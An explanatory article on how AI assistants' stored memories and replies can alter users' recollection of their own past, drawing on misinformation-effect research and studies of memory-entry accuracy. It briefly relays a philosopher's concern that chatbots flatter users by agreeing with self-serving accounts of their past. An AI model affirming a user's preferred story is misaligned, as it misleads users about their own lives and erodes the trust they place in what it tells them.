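# How AI assistants that recall a user's past can change the user's memory

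## What happens when an assistant tells you about your own past?

Autobiographical memory is a person's memory of their own life, including single events (a dinner, a first day at work) and general facts about themselves (where they grew up, whom they trust). People have long kept some of it in diaries, photographs and the memories of relatives. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now store some of it too. They keep notes on what users tell them and can use those notes in later conversations to answer questions about events from months earlier.

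When an assistant describes a user's past, it writes a new sentence each time, unlike a diary, which keeps the user's own words. People partly rebuild a memory when they recall it. Because the user reads the assistant's sentence during this rebuilding, some of its wording may become part of the memory.

In an invented example, a user writes to an assistant in March, "dinner with Priya at the harbour, argued about money, left early". The assistant saves the note "user fell out with Priya over a loan". In November the user asks what happened that night, and the assistant replies, "You fell out with Priya over a loan she hadn't repaid, and you left the dinner at the harbour early."

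### How people rebuild an evening

Psychologists distinguish encoding, when a person forms a memory during or just after an event, from retrieval, when they bring it back later. In his 1932 book *Remembering*, the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett argued that people rebuild their memories rather than play them back like recordings. He had people read unfamiliar stories, most famously a folk tale called *The War of the Ghosts*, and write them out from memory. In some experiments he passed one person's version on to the next. The stories came out shorter and altered. Bartlett concluded that remembering is "an imaginative reconstruction, or construction", which a person builds from a few details that stand out, a mass of past experience and their present attitude to it.

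Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that neither Bartlett's experiments nor his theory support the claim that memory is always unreliable. Textbooks often draw that conclusion from his work, and Bartlett himself sometimes wrote as if it followed. He chose the folk tale partly because he expected such material to change in the retelling. His theory also predicts that people keep material more or less as it was when it fits their existing frameworks well, and distort it when it fits badly. He reported that one woman could still recall two of the tale's proper names some ten years later. A rebuilt memory can therefore be accurate, and the user in the example may recall the harbour perfectly well in November without any help.

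In *The Construction of Autobiographical Memories in the Self-Memory System*, Conway and Pleydell-Pearce (2000) propose a model in which a memory is a temporary construction that a person assembles from stored knowledge about their life. The person's current goals affect which knowledge they can reach. This knowledge has three levels. Lifetime periods are the broadest ("the year I rented the flat by the station"). General events are narrower and include repeated or related events, such as dinners with Priya. Event detail is the most specific, such as the sights, sounds and feelings of one particular evening. Conway, Singer and Tagini (2004) revised the model in *The Self and Autobiographical Memory*, adding that a deliberate search usually starts with general events and moves towards the detail.

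Detail is also the first thing people forget. Conway and colleagues hold that most of it goes quickly, possibly much of it overnight, and that people keep the part that bears on their goals. If they are right, the user in November probably knows that they used to have dinners with Priya and that one went badly, but remembers little of the evening itself. The assistant's reply supplies details that the user has probably forgotten.

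Two demands shape the memory the user then constructs. The first is correspondence, which requires a memory to match what happened. Someone who could not recall locking the front door would keep going back to lock it. The second is coherence, which requires a memory to fit the person's settled self-image. Conway and colleagues give the example of a man who thinks of himself as practical rather than intellectual and may recall mostly bad memories of university. In their account, correspondence matters most in the short term, and coherence becomes the stronger demand as the months pass. A user who already thinks of themselves as the friend who always pays would presumably find it easy to accept in November that a loan was never repaid, but might have objected in March.

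It matters whether they accept it, because people use these memories. Bluck (2003), in *Autobiographical Memory*, describes three uses: feeling like the same person over time, forming and keeping relationships, and making decisions. Bluck, Alea and colleagues, in *A Tale of Three Functions*, turned the scheme into a questionnaire, and the answers of 167 people gave it some support, though a questionnaire can only show what people think they use their memories for. Bluck points out that the uses overlap, and the memory of the loan would serve all three. It would affect whether the user sees themselves as generous or as easily taken advantage of, whether they ring Priya, and whether they lend money to the next friend who asks.

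### Believing and remembering

Suppose the user accepts that there was a loan. They might simply believe it, the way people believe family stories about their own infancy. Or they might have the experience of remembering it, including Priya's face when the subject came up and the awkward pause. Psychologists call the first belief and the second recollection. The two are easy to confuse because they usually occur together.

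The clearest evidence that recollection and belief can separate comes from people who remember events they no longer believe happened. The psychologist Jean Piaget had a vivid childhood memory of someone trying to kidnap him. He later learned that the story was made up, but he still "saw" it as an adult. The neurologist Oliver Sacks had a similar memory of a bomb falling near his home, which he eventually traced to a relative's letter. Otgaar, Mazzoni and Scoboria, in *On the Existence and Implications of Nonbelieved Memories*, report that such cases are not rare. In the first systematic study, about 20% of the people researchers screened could describe such a memory, and they rated it about as high on visual detail and the sense of reliving as memories they still believed. The figure depends on how researchers ask. When they simply requested events from a given period of life, only 3.0%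 to 6.4% of the events people reported were ones they no longer believed.

The most common reason people gave for no longer believing an event had happened was that somebody told them it had not. In experiments too, when experimenters disputed actions that participants remembered performing, belief fell more than recollection. Otgaar and colleagues note that this held whether or not participants had really performed the actions. So another person can persuade someone to stop believing a true memory even though they can still picture the event. These experiments used human experimenters, and a chatbot may be more or less persuasive.

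The distinction between belief and recollection also affects how to interpret any experiment on this subject. A participant who answers yes to "was there a loan?" has shown that they believe there was one. Researchers need to ask what the participant can see, hear or relive to find out whether they also remember it.

### Four kinds of words in one sentence

The November reply is a single sentence in one confident tone, but its words have four different origins.

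| Words in the reply | Kind | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| "Priya", "dinner", "at the harbour", "left … early" | Stored record | The user's own words from March |
| "fell out with" | Stored summary | The assistant's condensed version of "argued" and "left early" |
| "over a loan" | Inference | The assistant's conclusion from "money", saved in March |
| "she hadn't repaid" | Guess | Nothing in storage; it fills a gap in the story |

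A stored record is the user's own words or data as the assistant keeps them. A stored summary is the assistant's condensed account of what the user said, and even a faithful one shifts the meaning a little. For example, "fell out" suggests weeks of silence, while friends who argued may be fine by the weekend. An inference is something the assistant concluded but the user never said. The money could have been the restaurant bill, the rent, or the price of a holiday. The saved line from March is therefore a summary that contains an inference, and its wording doesn't show which part was inferred.

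A guess, unlike an inference, has no particular evidence behind it. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) describes two places where an assistant holds information. External storage holds records such as conversation logs and user profiles, while the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold general patterns from a vast amount of text. In the example, the first three kinds of words come from storage. "She hadn't repaid" is a guess that can only come from the weights, presumably because when people write about a loan that caused a quarrel, it usually hasn't been paid back. Bartlett's readers did something similar when they filled out a half-remembered story with what usually happens in stories.

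Real memory entries show the same gradation. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved about real users and had another language model grade each one against what the user had typed. The five grades were directly stated, paraphrased or summarised, logically inferred, weakly supported, and unsupported or contradicted. Most entries received one of the first two grades. However, when one participant typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." The grader called that weakly supported. The participant might have been buying a present. Another participant asked for cheap meals that would give more energy through the day, and the saved entry said he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. The grader called that logically inferred. "Over a loan" would probably be graded similarly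 to one of these two entries. The scale would not cover "She hadn't repaid", because the study graded only saved entries, and a guess of this sort first appears in the reply.

A user can check what an assistant says about their past against the information it has saved, but they may not be able to see all of that information. OpenAI, for example, describes ChatGPT's memory summary as "a high-level view" that does not necessarily include every detail or source.

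### The assistant as co-author

It is fair to call the assistant a "co-author" as long as this doesn't imply intention. The assistant selects what to save, and its saved line kept the quarrel but left out the harbour. Users have little control over this step, since Dash and colleagues found an explicit user request behind only 4% of the entries. The assistant also chooses the wording and the order. The user's message began with a dinner, but the reply begins with a falling-out and mentions the dinner as the place where it happened. The user can then accept the account, reject it ("it wasn't a loan, it was the bill"), or repeat it to a friend or back to the assistant.

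People often help each other interpret their own pasts. *Knowing oneself through and with AI* (Osler, 2025), a philosopher's account of how chatbots enter into the stories people tell about themselves, gives the example of a sister who will readily confirm that someone was a bossy older sibling but would doubt that they were quiet. A chatbot can play a similar part. If someone describes a hard conversation at work and the chatbot praises their courage, it gives them an interpretation of the day that they might not have reached alone. Osler has three worries about this. Chatbots learn from text that is full of social prejudice, so their interpretations are less neutral than they look. Users may still defer to chatbots because they seem impartial and well informed. Users may also have too much control, since chatbots tend to agree with people, and someone who steers one towards a flattering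 story won't be challenged as they would be by the sister.

Osler also grants that a chatbot is not placed in the world in the right way to narrate experiences that its user does not remember. That seems too generous for an assistant with stored notes. By November the user has forgotten most of the evening, and the assistant narrates it anyway. Dorri and Zwick see this more clearly. They imagine a financial assistant that reminds a user of regrets the user voiced a year before. The reminder may be useful, but it also makes the assistant the authoritative narrator of a shared past that only the assistant can look up. Their argument is conceptual and offers propositions for others to test. They also credit the machine with a more accurate memory than the Priya case suggests. The line about the loan stayed the same, word for word, for eight months, but it already went beyond the evidence when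 the assistant saved it.

Users respond differently to what an assistant tells them. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who talked with chatbots that imitate someone who has died. One woman corrected the imitation of her father when it sounded wrong, telling it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." A man whose chatbot imitated his uncle explained its repeated forgetting by his uncle's advanced age. These cases are only an analogy, because mourners have reasons to want the illusion to hold, and someone asking an assistant about a dinner doesn't have those reasons.

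It probably helps users to see an assistant's account of their past as a draft. *StorySage* (Talaei, Hippler and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that interviews people and writes their autobiographies. Twenty adults who saw a prototype noticed invented material in the text and felt it lacked their own voice. The later version gives users the updated chapters to edit after every session. A reply in an ordinary chat does not look like a draft, and the user reads it and types the next question.

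### What the March message is evidence of

An assistant could avoid most of these problems by quoting the March message word for word. The user would then know what they had written, but not necessarily what happened. The grades that Dash and colleagues used have the same limit, because an entry graded "directly stated" can be false if the user was mistaken at the time.

People also adjust a story for whoever is listening. Bluck describes work by the psychologist Monisha Pasupathi, who compared how people remembered feeling during an everyday event with how they remembered feeling when they later told someone about it. Positive emotion was about the same in both, but negative emotion was weaker in the telling, though Bluck leaves open whether the bad feeling had really faded. A message to an assistant is also a telling. This one is only eleven words long, and it is unclear from the message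 who left early, so the "you" came from the assistant. If Priya had written a line about the same evening, it might have read "heard about the rent again, went home before the food came".

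## How accurate are assistants' records of their users?

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next. When ChatGPT mentions something a user wrote months ago, the software around the model has saved some text, retrieved it and given it to the model with the user's new question. The model writes its reply from that combined text. In the Priya example, the loan entered at the start of this process and the missed repayment at the end, but mistakes can also enter at other points.

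### From a message to a reply

The process starts when a model checks whether the user's message contains anything worth keeping and, if so, writes a short note about it. The note can leave things out, as the one about Priya left out the harbour, or add things the user didn't say. One participant in the study by Dash and colleagues asked ChatGPT to change somebody's occupation to something more interesting than travel writer and photographer. ChatGPT saved the new occupation as creative director for a sustainable fashion brand, which was not in the participant's message and was presumably ChatGPT's own suggestion.

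Some assistants also have a background process that combines many conversations into one profile, and it can mistake two evenings or two people for one. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists known errors in Google's Gemini, which can draw on a user's email and photos as well as their chats. For example, Gemini might infer from a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets that the user likes the genre, when the tickets were a birthday present for the user's brother.

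A correct note can also go out of date. Gemini might suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left. It can also mistake a plan for something that happened. If it has a confirmation email for a booking the user later cancelled, it may treat the user as having gone. This second error seems worse for autobiographical memory, because the record contains an event that never took place.

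When the user asks a question, the software has to choose what to show the model. Gemini can take in about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, but according to Venkatachary, a person's emails and photos often exceed that many times over. The software usually searches for the stored passages most relevant to the question, but it can miss one that would have changed the answer. The model then writes the reply, which may include guesses like the one about the missed repayment.

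| Error | Where it enters | How it could happen with Priya |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Saving | The note leaves out the harbour |
| Unsupported inference | Saving | "Money" becomes "a loan" |
| Wrong person | Saving or combining | The user's sister had the argument, and the assistant records it as the user's |
| Merging | Combining | Details of a second dinner become part of the first |
| Going out of date | Storage | The two friends made up in May, but the note still has them apart |
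| Missed retrieval | Searching | The search finds the quarrel but not the April message about the restaurant bill |
| Gap-filling | Replying | "She hadn't repaid" |

An assistant may repeat one of these errors after the user corrects it. Venkatachary gives the example of someone who tells Gemini they don't usually eat steak and gets another steakhouse recommendation a week later.

### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

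OpenAI began testing memory with a small group of ChatGPT users on 13 February 2024, according to its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), and launched it that April. The feature, "saved memories", kept a list of short notes that users could open and delete. Users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details by itself.

The assistant nearly always saved entries without being asked. Dash and colleagues obtained the chat histories of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had used their right under European data protection law to get a copy of their data. The 2,050 entries concerned 65 of them. The researchers found the 84 explicit requests, the 4% mentioned earlier, by searching the messages behind the entries for words such as "remember", "store" and "save". A word search will miss some requests, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026)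 found nearly the same share in a larger sample, attributing 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates to a user's command.

About half of the entries (52%) contained psychological information, which covers wishes, plans, feelings and beliefs. The figure includes those that users stated outright, so it is not the share of entries in which ChatGPT guessed at someone's state of mind. Wishes and preferences were the most common, appearing in 73% of the psychological entries, while emotions appeared in 14%. One entry recorded that a user had a fear of failure, particularly about major career decisions, and it would count as psychological whether or not the user had said so.

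The grades described earlier come closer to an answer, though they cover all the entries together. The grading model rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. So about one entry in eleven had little or no support. The 65 people had about 32 entries each on average, including roughly three of these.

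That estimate could be too high or too low. The grader had no access to files that participants had uploaded, so it marked some entries as unsupported when the information was probably in a file. It also counted ChatGPT's earlier memories as evidence, along with what the user had typed, so an early mistake could make a later entry look well supported. If ChatGPT had saved the line about the loan in March and "user lends money to friends" in June, the first would count as evidence for the second.

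Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the memories were "directly grounded" in the user's context, but this figure is the average proportion of an entry's words that also appear somewhere in the user's history, again including earlier memories. The entry "User fell out with Priya over a loan" could score well if the user had once asked about a student loan.

### From a list to a profile

On 10 April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as its list of saved memories, using the first version of a background process the company calls dreaming. On 4 June 2026 it began rolling out a much stronger version, which keeps rewriting a broad profile of the user. According to an OpenAI FAQ quoted by the technology site Thurrott, the company made the change because saved memories often went stale and could contradict each other, as with "I'm training for a marathon"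 and "I sprained my ankle". Those two notes could both be true, a month apart. An assistant recommending shoes needs only the newer one, but a user asking what their spring was like needs both, with dates.

OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives an example of how the new system updates memories as time passes. After a planned trip ends, the system revises "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This prevents an error the old system could make, which was to keep recommending restaurants in Singapore to someone who had flown home. But if the user had cancelled the trip without telling ChatGPT, the same revision would record a trip that never happened.

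OpenAI tested three generations of ChatGPT's memory system. The 2024 version scored 41.5% on factual recall, according to Glasp's *Your AI Is Dreaming About You*. The 2025 version scored 67.9% and the 2026 version 82.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*. Between 2025 and 2026, the score for following preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, and the score for questions whose right answer changes over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%.

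In one example from the recall test, a user asks what they'd need to buy for automatic flash with their underwater photography setup, without naming the camera. A good reply uses the camera and housing that the user described in earlier chats. OpenAI scored replies on whether they used the relevant context correctly, and the score doubled in two years.

OpenAI published only the totals, so we can't tell how many of the other 17.2% of answers said something false about the user. In a failed answer, the assistant might, for example, have given generic advice that ignored the camera (an omission) or named a camera the user never owned (an invention). These failures have very different effects on a user's memory, because someone who gets generic advice hasn't read a false detail about their own past.

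The test does not measure a third kind of failure. Every question requires a fact about the user that the assistant should know, so "I have no record of that" is never the right reply, and an assistant would lose no points for always giving some answer. The test also checks the truth of only those facts in the profile that its questions need. If the Priya user's profile contained the loan, a question about cameras would not reveal it.

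*ConMem* (2026) tests whether assistants misuse what they remember. For each candidate memory, it has a model write three questions: one that needs the memory for a good answer, one unrelated to the memory, and one that includes a change, such as a different person or an updated fact, that makes it wrong to apply the memory. An assistant that recalls memories well but judges poorly when to apply them would do well on the first question and badly on the third.

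### What users can check

Users of ChatGPT's new memory system can read a summary of what it remembers and correct it, for example by highlighting a phrase, but the summary is incomplete. A list of sources sometimes appears under a reply, with links to the past chats or emails that contributed to it, but this list can also be incomplete, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a subject but doesn't delete the original source. Users can switch back to the older list of separate memories where that option is available.

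Anthropic has moved Claude's memory in the opposite direction. The older version condensed a user's chats into a summary every 24 hours, and Syracuse University told its staff and students that it reached all users, free and paid, in March 2026. Anthropic has since moved nearly everyone to a version that saves separate topics during the chat. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that these topics list everything Claude remembers, and users can open, edit or delete each one. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats and cite them with links to the original conversations. Such a link would be the most useful feature for the Priya user, because it leads back to the eleven words they typed in March.

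The record is incomplete, partly by design. Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics unless the user turns that option on, so an account of someone's year drawn from its memory might omit an illness that dominated that year. Deleting a conversation doesn't delete the memories Claude made from it, and the same can be true of ChatGPT's saved memories. A user who deletes a chat for privacy may therefore be left with only the assistant's version of what they said.

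Gemini has drawn on past chats since 13 February 2025 (Citron, 2025, *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*). It also saves information at users' request, and they can view, edit and delete it. Since January 2026 users have been able to connect Gmail, Google Photos and other services, which Gemini searches when a question seems to call for it. The possible sources of a statement by Gemini are therefore much harder to check than a list of notes. A label under a reply can show that Gemini used saved information, but Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that the label sometimes appears by mistake.

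In June 2026, Android Authority's *Gemini 'Personal snapshot' will make it a breeze to review* reported that Google was preparing a button that prompts Gemini to describe the information it has about the user and accept corrections. This would help, though Gemini would presumably write a new description each time and could omit details or fill in gaps, as it could in any other reply.

Users can also carry errors from one assistant to another. Google's *Make the switch* describes how users can ask their current assistant for a summary of what it knows about them and paste the answer into Gemini. If the user in the Priya example did this, Gemini would receive the loan as text that the user had supplied.

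### Feeding false information to the memory

OpenAI's tests measure whether an assistant can use correct information. Ding and Wu (2026), in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, also tested what happens when some of the information is wrong. They point out that established tests of memory over long conversations, such as LongMemEval and LoCoMo, mainly report whether the final answers were right, which doesn't show how a system handled a change or a contradiction along the way. Their test, MemProbe, is partly based on experiments in which psychologists gave people misleading details after an event.

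MemProbe has 56 episodes, each a series of about 22 chat sessions. An early session establishes a fact, such as which gym the user goes to, and a later one mentions a different gym. The system then answers four questions, for example about the current gym, the previous one, whether anything really changed, and where the other name came from. In the 14 misinformation episodes, the right response depends on where the conflicting detail came from. The system should accept a reliable correction from the user but reject a rumour, an outdated reading from a tool, or something an assistant made up in an earlier reply.

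Ding and Wu ran the test on six memory systems that developers can build into their own assistants. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were not among them. For comparison, they also gave a model the complete conversations, and it got 51 of the 56 misinformation questions right. The best memory system, A-MEM, got 48, followed by Cognee with 45, LangMem with 37, Graphiti with 34, MemoryOS with 31 and Mem0 with 26.

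Systems lost points in the misinformation episodes not only for accepting falsehoods but also for missing a genuine correction, forgetting the earlier fact or failing to name a source, so Mem0's result does not mean that it accepted 30 falsehoods. Systems that did well on these episodes also did well on the other three kinds, so the scores probably reflect general competence more than a particular resistance to false information. Across the whole test, five of the six systems did worse in episodes where they should have accepted a change than in those where they should have kept the original fact.

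Two systems with similar overall scores could still give a user quite different accounts of the past. LangMem answered 65.2% of all questions correctly and Graphiti 62.5%. LangMem was better on what is currently true (80.4% against 66.1%), while Graphiti was much better on what used to be true (96.4% against 67.9%). Graphiti's strength is more useful for a question about an evening last March. However, MemProbe's facts are things such as gyms, coffee preferences and project deadlines, and a quarrel with a friend is harder to reduce to an old value and a new one.

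The test also shows how often a simple search misses evidence. In 12 episodes, Ding and Wu put the reason for a change in one session and the new fact in another. A basic system that searched past sessions answered 29.2% of the questions in these episodes correctly, compared with 79.0% in the other episodes. When the researchers gave the same model the relevant sessions, it got 89.6% right. The model could put the two pieces together, but the search had usually failed to find both. In the same way, an assistant might find the March message about the argument but miss the April one that explained the money.

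The systems did worst at remembering where information came from. Even the model with the full conversations got only 66.1% of the questions about sources and conflicting details right, and Mem0 got 17.7%. The researchers checked the source errors by hand and found that in 20 of Mem0's 27, the stored text no longer contained the source, so no model reading it could have recovered the answer. The same was true of 2 of the 8 errors for A-MEM, which keeps more of the original context. An assistant that has lost the source can still repeat that the quarrel was over a loan, but it can't tell the user whether they ever said so.

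## How does wrong information after an event change memory?

When the assistant in the Priya example mentions a loan, the user reads a detail they never supplied about an evening eight months earlier. Psychologists have studied situations like this since the early 1970s, mostly with films and slides of accidents and thefts. Post-event information is anything a person reads, hears or sees about an event after it happened. The misinformation effect is the drop in a person's accuracy about an event after they encounter wrong information about it.

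In most of the experiments, people see an event, then receive partly false information about it, then take a test on what they saw. Martínez, Barberia and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2024), in *Proneness to false memory generation predicts pseudoscientific belief endorsement*, ran a typical version online with 170 people. The participants looked at two sets of 50 photographs, one of which showed a man breaking into a car. A day later they read 50 sentences about each set, 12 of them false. Someone who had seen the man open the car door with a credit card might read that he used a hanger. After another 10 to 15 minutes, they answered multiple-choice questions about the photographs. The options were what they had seen, what they had read, and something that was in neither. Some participants saw the hanger and read about the credit card, so the researchers could rule out that one answer was simply more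 plausible.

In ordinary life, an assistant's reply about a past event is the second stage, and what the user later tells a friend about the event is the third.

### Smashed cars and broken glass

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film, the students described the accident in their own words and then answered questions about it, including one about the cars' speed. The researchers varied only the verb in that question.

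| Verb in the question | Average estimate (mph) |
|---|---|
| contacted | 31.8 |
| hit | 34.0 |
| bumped | 38.1 |
| collided | 39.3 |
| smashed | 40.8 |

The cars' real speeds had much less effect on the students' estimates. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the students estimated an average of 37.7 mph for a crash at 20 mph and 36.1 mph for one of the crashes at 40 mph.

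This doesn't yet show that anyone's memory changed. A student who is unsure whether the answer is 30 or 40 may pick the one that fits the verb. So Loftus and Palmer showed another 150 students a film of a multiple-car accident. They asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other and 50 how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. They didn't ask the other 50 about speed. A week later, without seeing the film again, the students answered ten more questions, including whether they had seen any broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 of the 50 "smashed" students said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" students and 6 of those who had not been asked about speed.

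The students whose question used "smashed" had also given higher speeds, and people who think a crash was fast will expect broken glass. Among students who had given similar speeds, the difference shrank from 18 percentage points to about 12 but did not disappear. Loftus and Palmer proposed that what people saw and what they heard later merge over time, until people can't tell which details came from which source.

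The numbers are small, and 34 of the 50 "smashed" students correctly said there was no glass. Answering yes on a questionnaire also shows that a student believed there was glass, not necessarily that they remembered seeing it. Still, the experiment closely matches one part of the November reply. Like "smashed", the assistant's "fell out with" is stronger wording for something that did happen. If the result applies here, a user who reads the reply might later remember raised voices or a slammed door that neither the note nor the reply mentioned.

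### The stop sign

The best-known version of the procedure is in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978), which tested 1,242 people in a pilot study and five experiments. Most saw 30 colour slides in which a red Datsun drives to a corner, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. Half saw a stop sign at the corner and half saw a yield sign (the American "give way"). They then answered 20 questions, the seventeenth of which was whether another car had passed the Datsun "while it was stopped at the stop sign" or, for other participants, at the yield sign. This is a leading question because it presupposes the sign while asking about something else.

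In the first experiment, 195 students did an unrelated task for 20 minutes and then chose between a slide with a stop sign and one with a yield sign. Of those whose question had mentioned the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those whose question had mentioned the wrong one. That gap overstates the harm from the wrong sign, because mentioning the right one probably helped. The second experiment included a group whose question mentioned only "the intersection". In that experiment, 21 of 30 people chose correctly after a question with the right sign, 19 of 30 after one with no sign, and 13 of 30 after one with the wrong sign. Mentioning the wrong sign therefore lowered correct choices by about 20 percentage points compared with mentioning no sign.

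The third experiment, with 648 students, is the most relevant to an assistant because it varied the timing. Some students answered the misleading question right after the slides, and others just before the test, which came between 20 minutes and a week after the slides. On average, 46% of those who read the misleading question early chose correctly, and 31.5% of those who read it late did. Students who read nothing about a sign were guessing by the second day. Those who read the misleading question late were also more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

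But a late question has two advantages: the memory of the slides is older, and the wrong sign is fresher in the student's mind. Loftus and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that a better design would have varied the two intervals separately. An assistant's reply in November has the same advantages, since the event is months old and the user reads the reply while trying to remember it.

### Did anyone lose a memory?

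Loftus and colleagues could not tell what had happened to the memory of the stop sign in people who chose the yield sign. The new information might have altered the original memory, or both might have remained, with people answering from the new one. In 1985 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued, more radically, that the standard test could produce the same results even if the misleading information did nothing to the original memory.

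In the fifth experiment of 1978, people saw slides of a different accident, with details such as a pair of skis leaning against a tree. Some then read a description that mentioned a shovel there. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 people saw the skis and 40 still remember them at the test. Without a misleading description, those 40 answer correctly and half of the other 60 guess correctly, which makes 70 correct answers.

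Suppose that another 100 people read about the shovel and that this doesn't damage their memory, so 40 still remember the skis. Of the other 60, 30 remember reading about a shovel and choose it, since they have no better information. The remaining 30 guess, and 15 are right, which brings the number of correct answers to 55. The 15-point gap between the two groups is almost exactly what Loftus and colleagues found (70.8% against 55.3%), even though nobody in this example has lost a memory. If 10 of the 40 who remember the skis also trust the written description over their own memory, the number of correct answers falls to 45.

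McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test removes the suggested item from the choices, so people would choose between the skis and something new, such as a sledge. Those who would have picked the shovel because they don't remember the skis now have to guess, while those who do remember them but would have deferred to the description pick the skis.

| Invented group of 100 people | Correct, skis or shovel | Correct, skis or sledge |
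|---|---|---|
| No misleading description | 70 | 70 |
| Misled; 30 without a memory choose the shovel | 55 | 70 |
| The same, and 10 who remember the skis defer | 45 | 70 |
| Instead of deferring, those 10 lose the memory | 45 | 65 |

Deference and real memory loss both give a result of 45 on the standard test, and only the modified test distinguishes them. McCloskey and Zaragoza ran the modified test with slides of a maintenance man repairing a chair. Someone who had seen him use a hammer might then read that he had used a screwdriver, and later choose between a hammer and a wrench. In six experiments, misled people did not do significantly worse than people who had not been misled, and McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that there was no evidence of damage to the original memory.

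### Later evidence

The last row of the table shows a weakness of the modified test. Ten people lost a memory but the score fell by only five, because half of them guessed correctly. A single experiment can easily miss a difference that small. Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994), in *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect*, therefore pooled 44 comparisons that had used the modified test. Only 14 were statistically significant individually, but on average misled people got 71.7% correct and the others 75.8%, a reliable difference. By the arithmetic above, about 8 people in 100 lost access to a memory they would otherwise have had, or roughly one in six of those who would have remembered. The real figure may be lower because, as Payne and colleagues point out, researchers may have been reluctant to publish experiments in which misled people did better.

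The evidence on deference is also mixed. After the second stop-sign experiment, Loftus and colleagues explained the purpose of the study and asked people which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Only two of the 17 misled people who had chosen wrongly (12%) said they had seen one sign and read about the other, so few were knowingly going along with the questionnaire. This result doesn't answer McCloskey and Zaragoza's other point, because someone who had forgotten the sign and filled the gap from the questionnaire wouldn't report a conflict either.

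Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, repeated the 1978 timing experiment online, using a crash filmed in the video game Grand Theft Auto and false statements from supposed fellow witnesses. They then ran it again with four signs to choose from and had people bet points on their answers, to encourage them to report what they really remembered. The misinformation effect was smaller but still there, so deference seems to explain only part of it.

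It is harder to settle whether the original memory survives. Shao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-stage neural pattern similarity in the hippocampus predicts false memory*, scanned the brains of 57 people as they saw pictures, read false sentences about them, and took a memory test. At the test, people chose the suggested detail 42% of the time and a third, unmentioned detail 14% of the time, so they were not just guessing. When they chose the suggested detail, activity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, resembled both the activity from seeing the original picture and the activity from reading the false sentence. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that both memories remained and competed. But because the resemblance is averaged over many answers, we can't tell from it whether any participant could have recalled the original detail.

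Wiechert and colleagues gave people the misleading account before the event instead of after it, and the effect disappeared. If people normally report the misleading detail just because it is more active in memory, the order shouldn't matter so much. The researchers therefore lean towards the view that later information overwrites the earlier memory or blocks access to it, though they warn that reversing the order may have changed other things. Blocking would also fit the brain scans, since a blocked memory still exists. But I don't think the two studies together settle whether the earlier memory is overwritten or blocked.

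For the user in the Priya example, whether the memory was erased or only blocked matters mainly if something later reminds them of the evening. If the assistant's version only blocked the memory of an argument about the rent, a reminder from Priya might bring it back.

### People who never noticed the sign

In the fourth experiment of 1978, 90 people saw the slides and immediately filled in a diagram of the scene with everything they could remember. Only 45% included the correct sign. Some of the others may have remembered it without drawing it, but many participants probably never had a memory of the sign that the questionnaire could damage.

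People who don't remember the original sign could still end up choosing the wrong one. Suppose that nobody in a group remembers the sign, that 37 people in 100 choose the one the questionnaire mentioned, and that the other 63 guess between the two. The group would choose the correct sign 31.5% of the time, the same as the students who read about the wrong sign just before the test. McCloskey and Zaragoza's argument is about whether a memory was lost, and it gives no reason to think that people won't report the wrong sign to the experimenter or anybody else.

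This is probably the more common case with an assistant. By November the user remembers little of the original event, so the assistant's reply mostly fills gaps instead of overwriting memories. Some people come to feel that they remember such a detail rather than that they read it. Why this happens is a question of source monitoring, which means judging where a remembered detail came from.

### How large is the effect?

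*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* combines 480 studies from 1975 to 2025, with 59,079 participants. Misleading information lowered memory scores by an average of 0.735 standard deviations, a large effect for psychology. If scores follow a bell curve, the average misled person did worse than about 77% of the people who were not misled.

However, the effects varied so much between experiments that their spread was larger than the average itself, and the analysis suggests treating the misinformation effect as several related phenomena. The average of 0.735 is therefore not a reliable forecast for an assistant, and the conditions of the particular conversation matter more.

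### What a reply in November has in its favour

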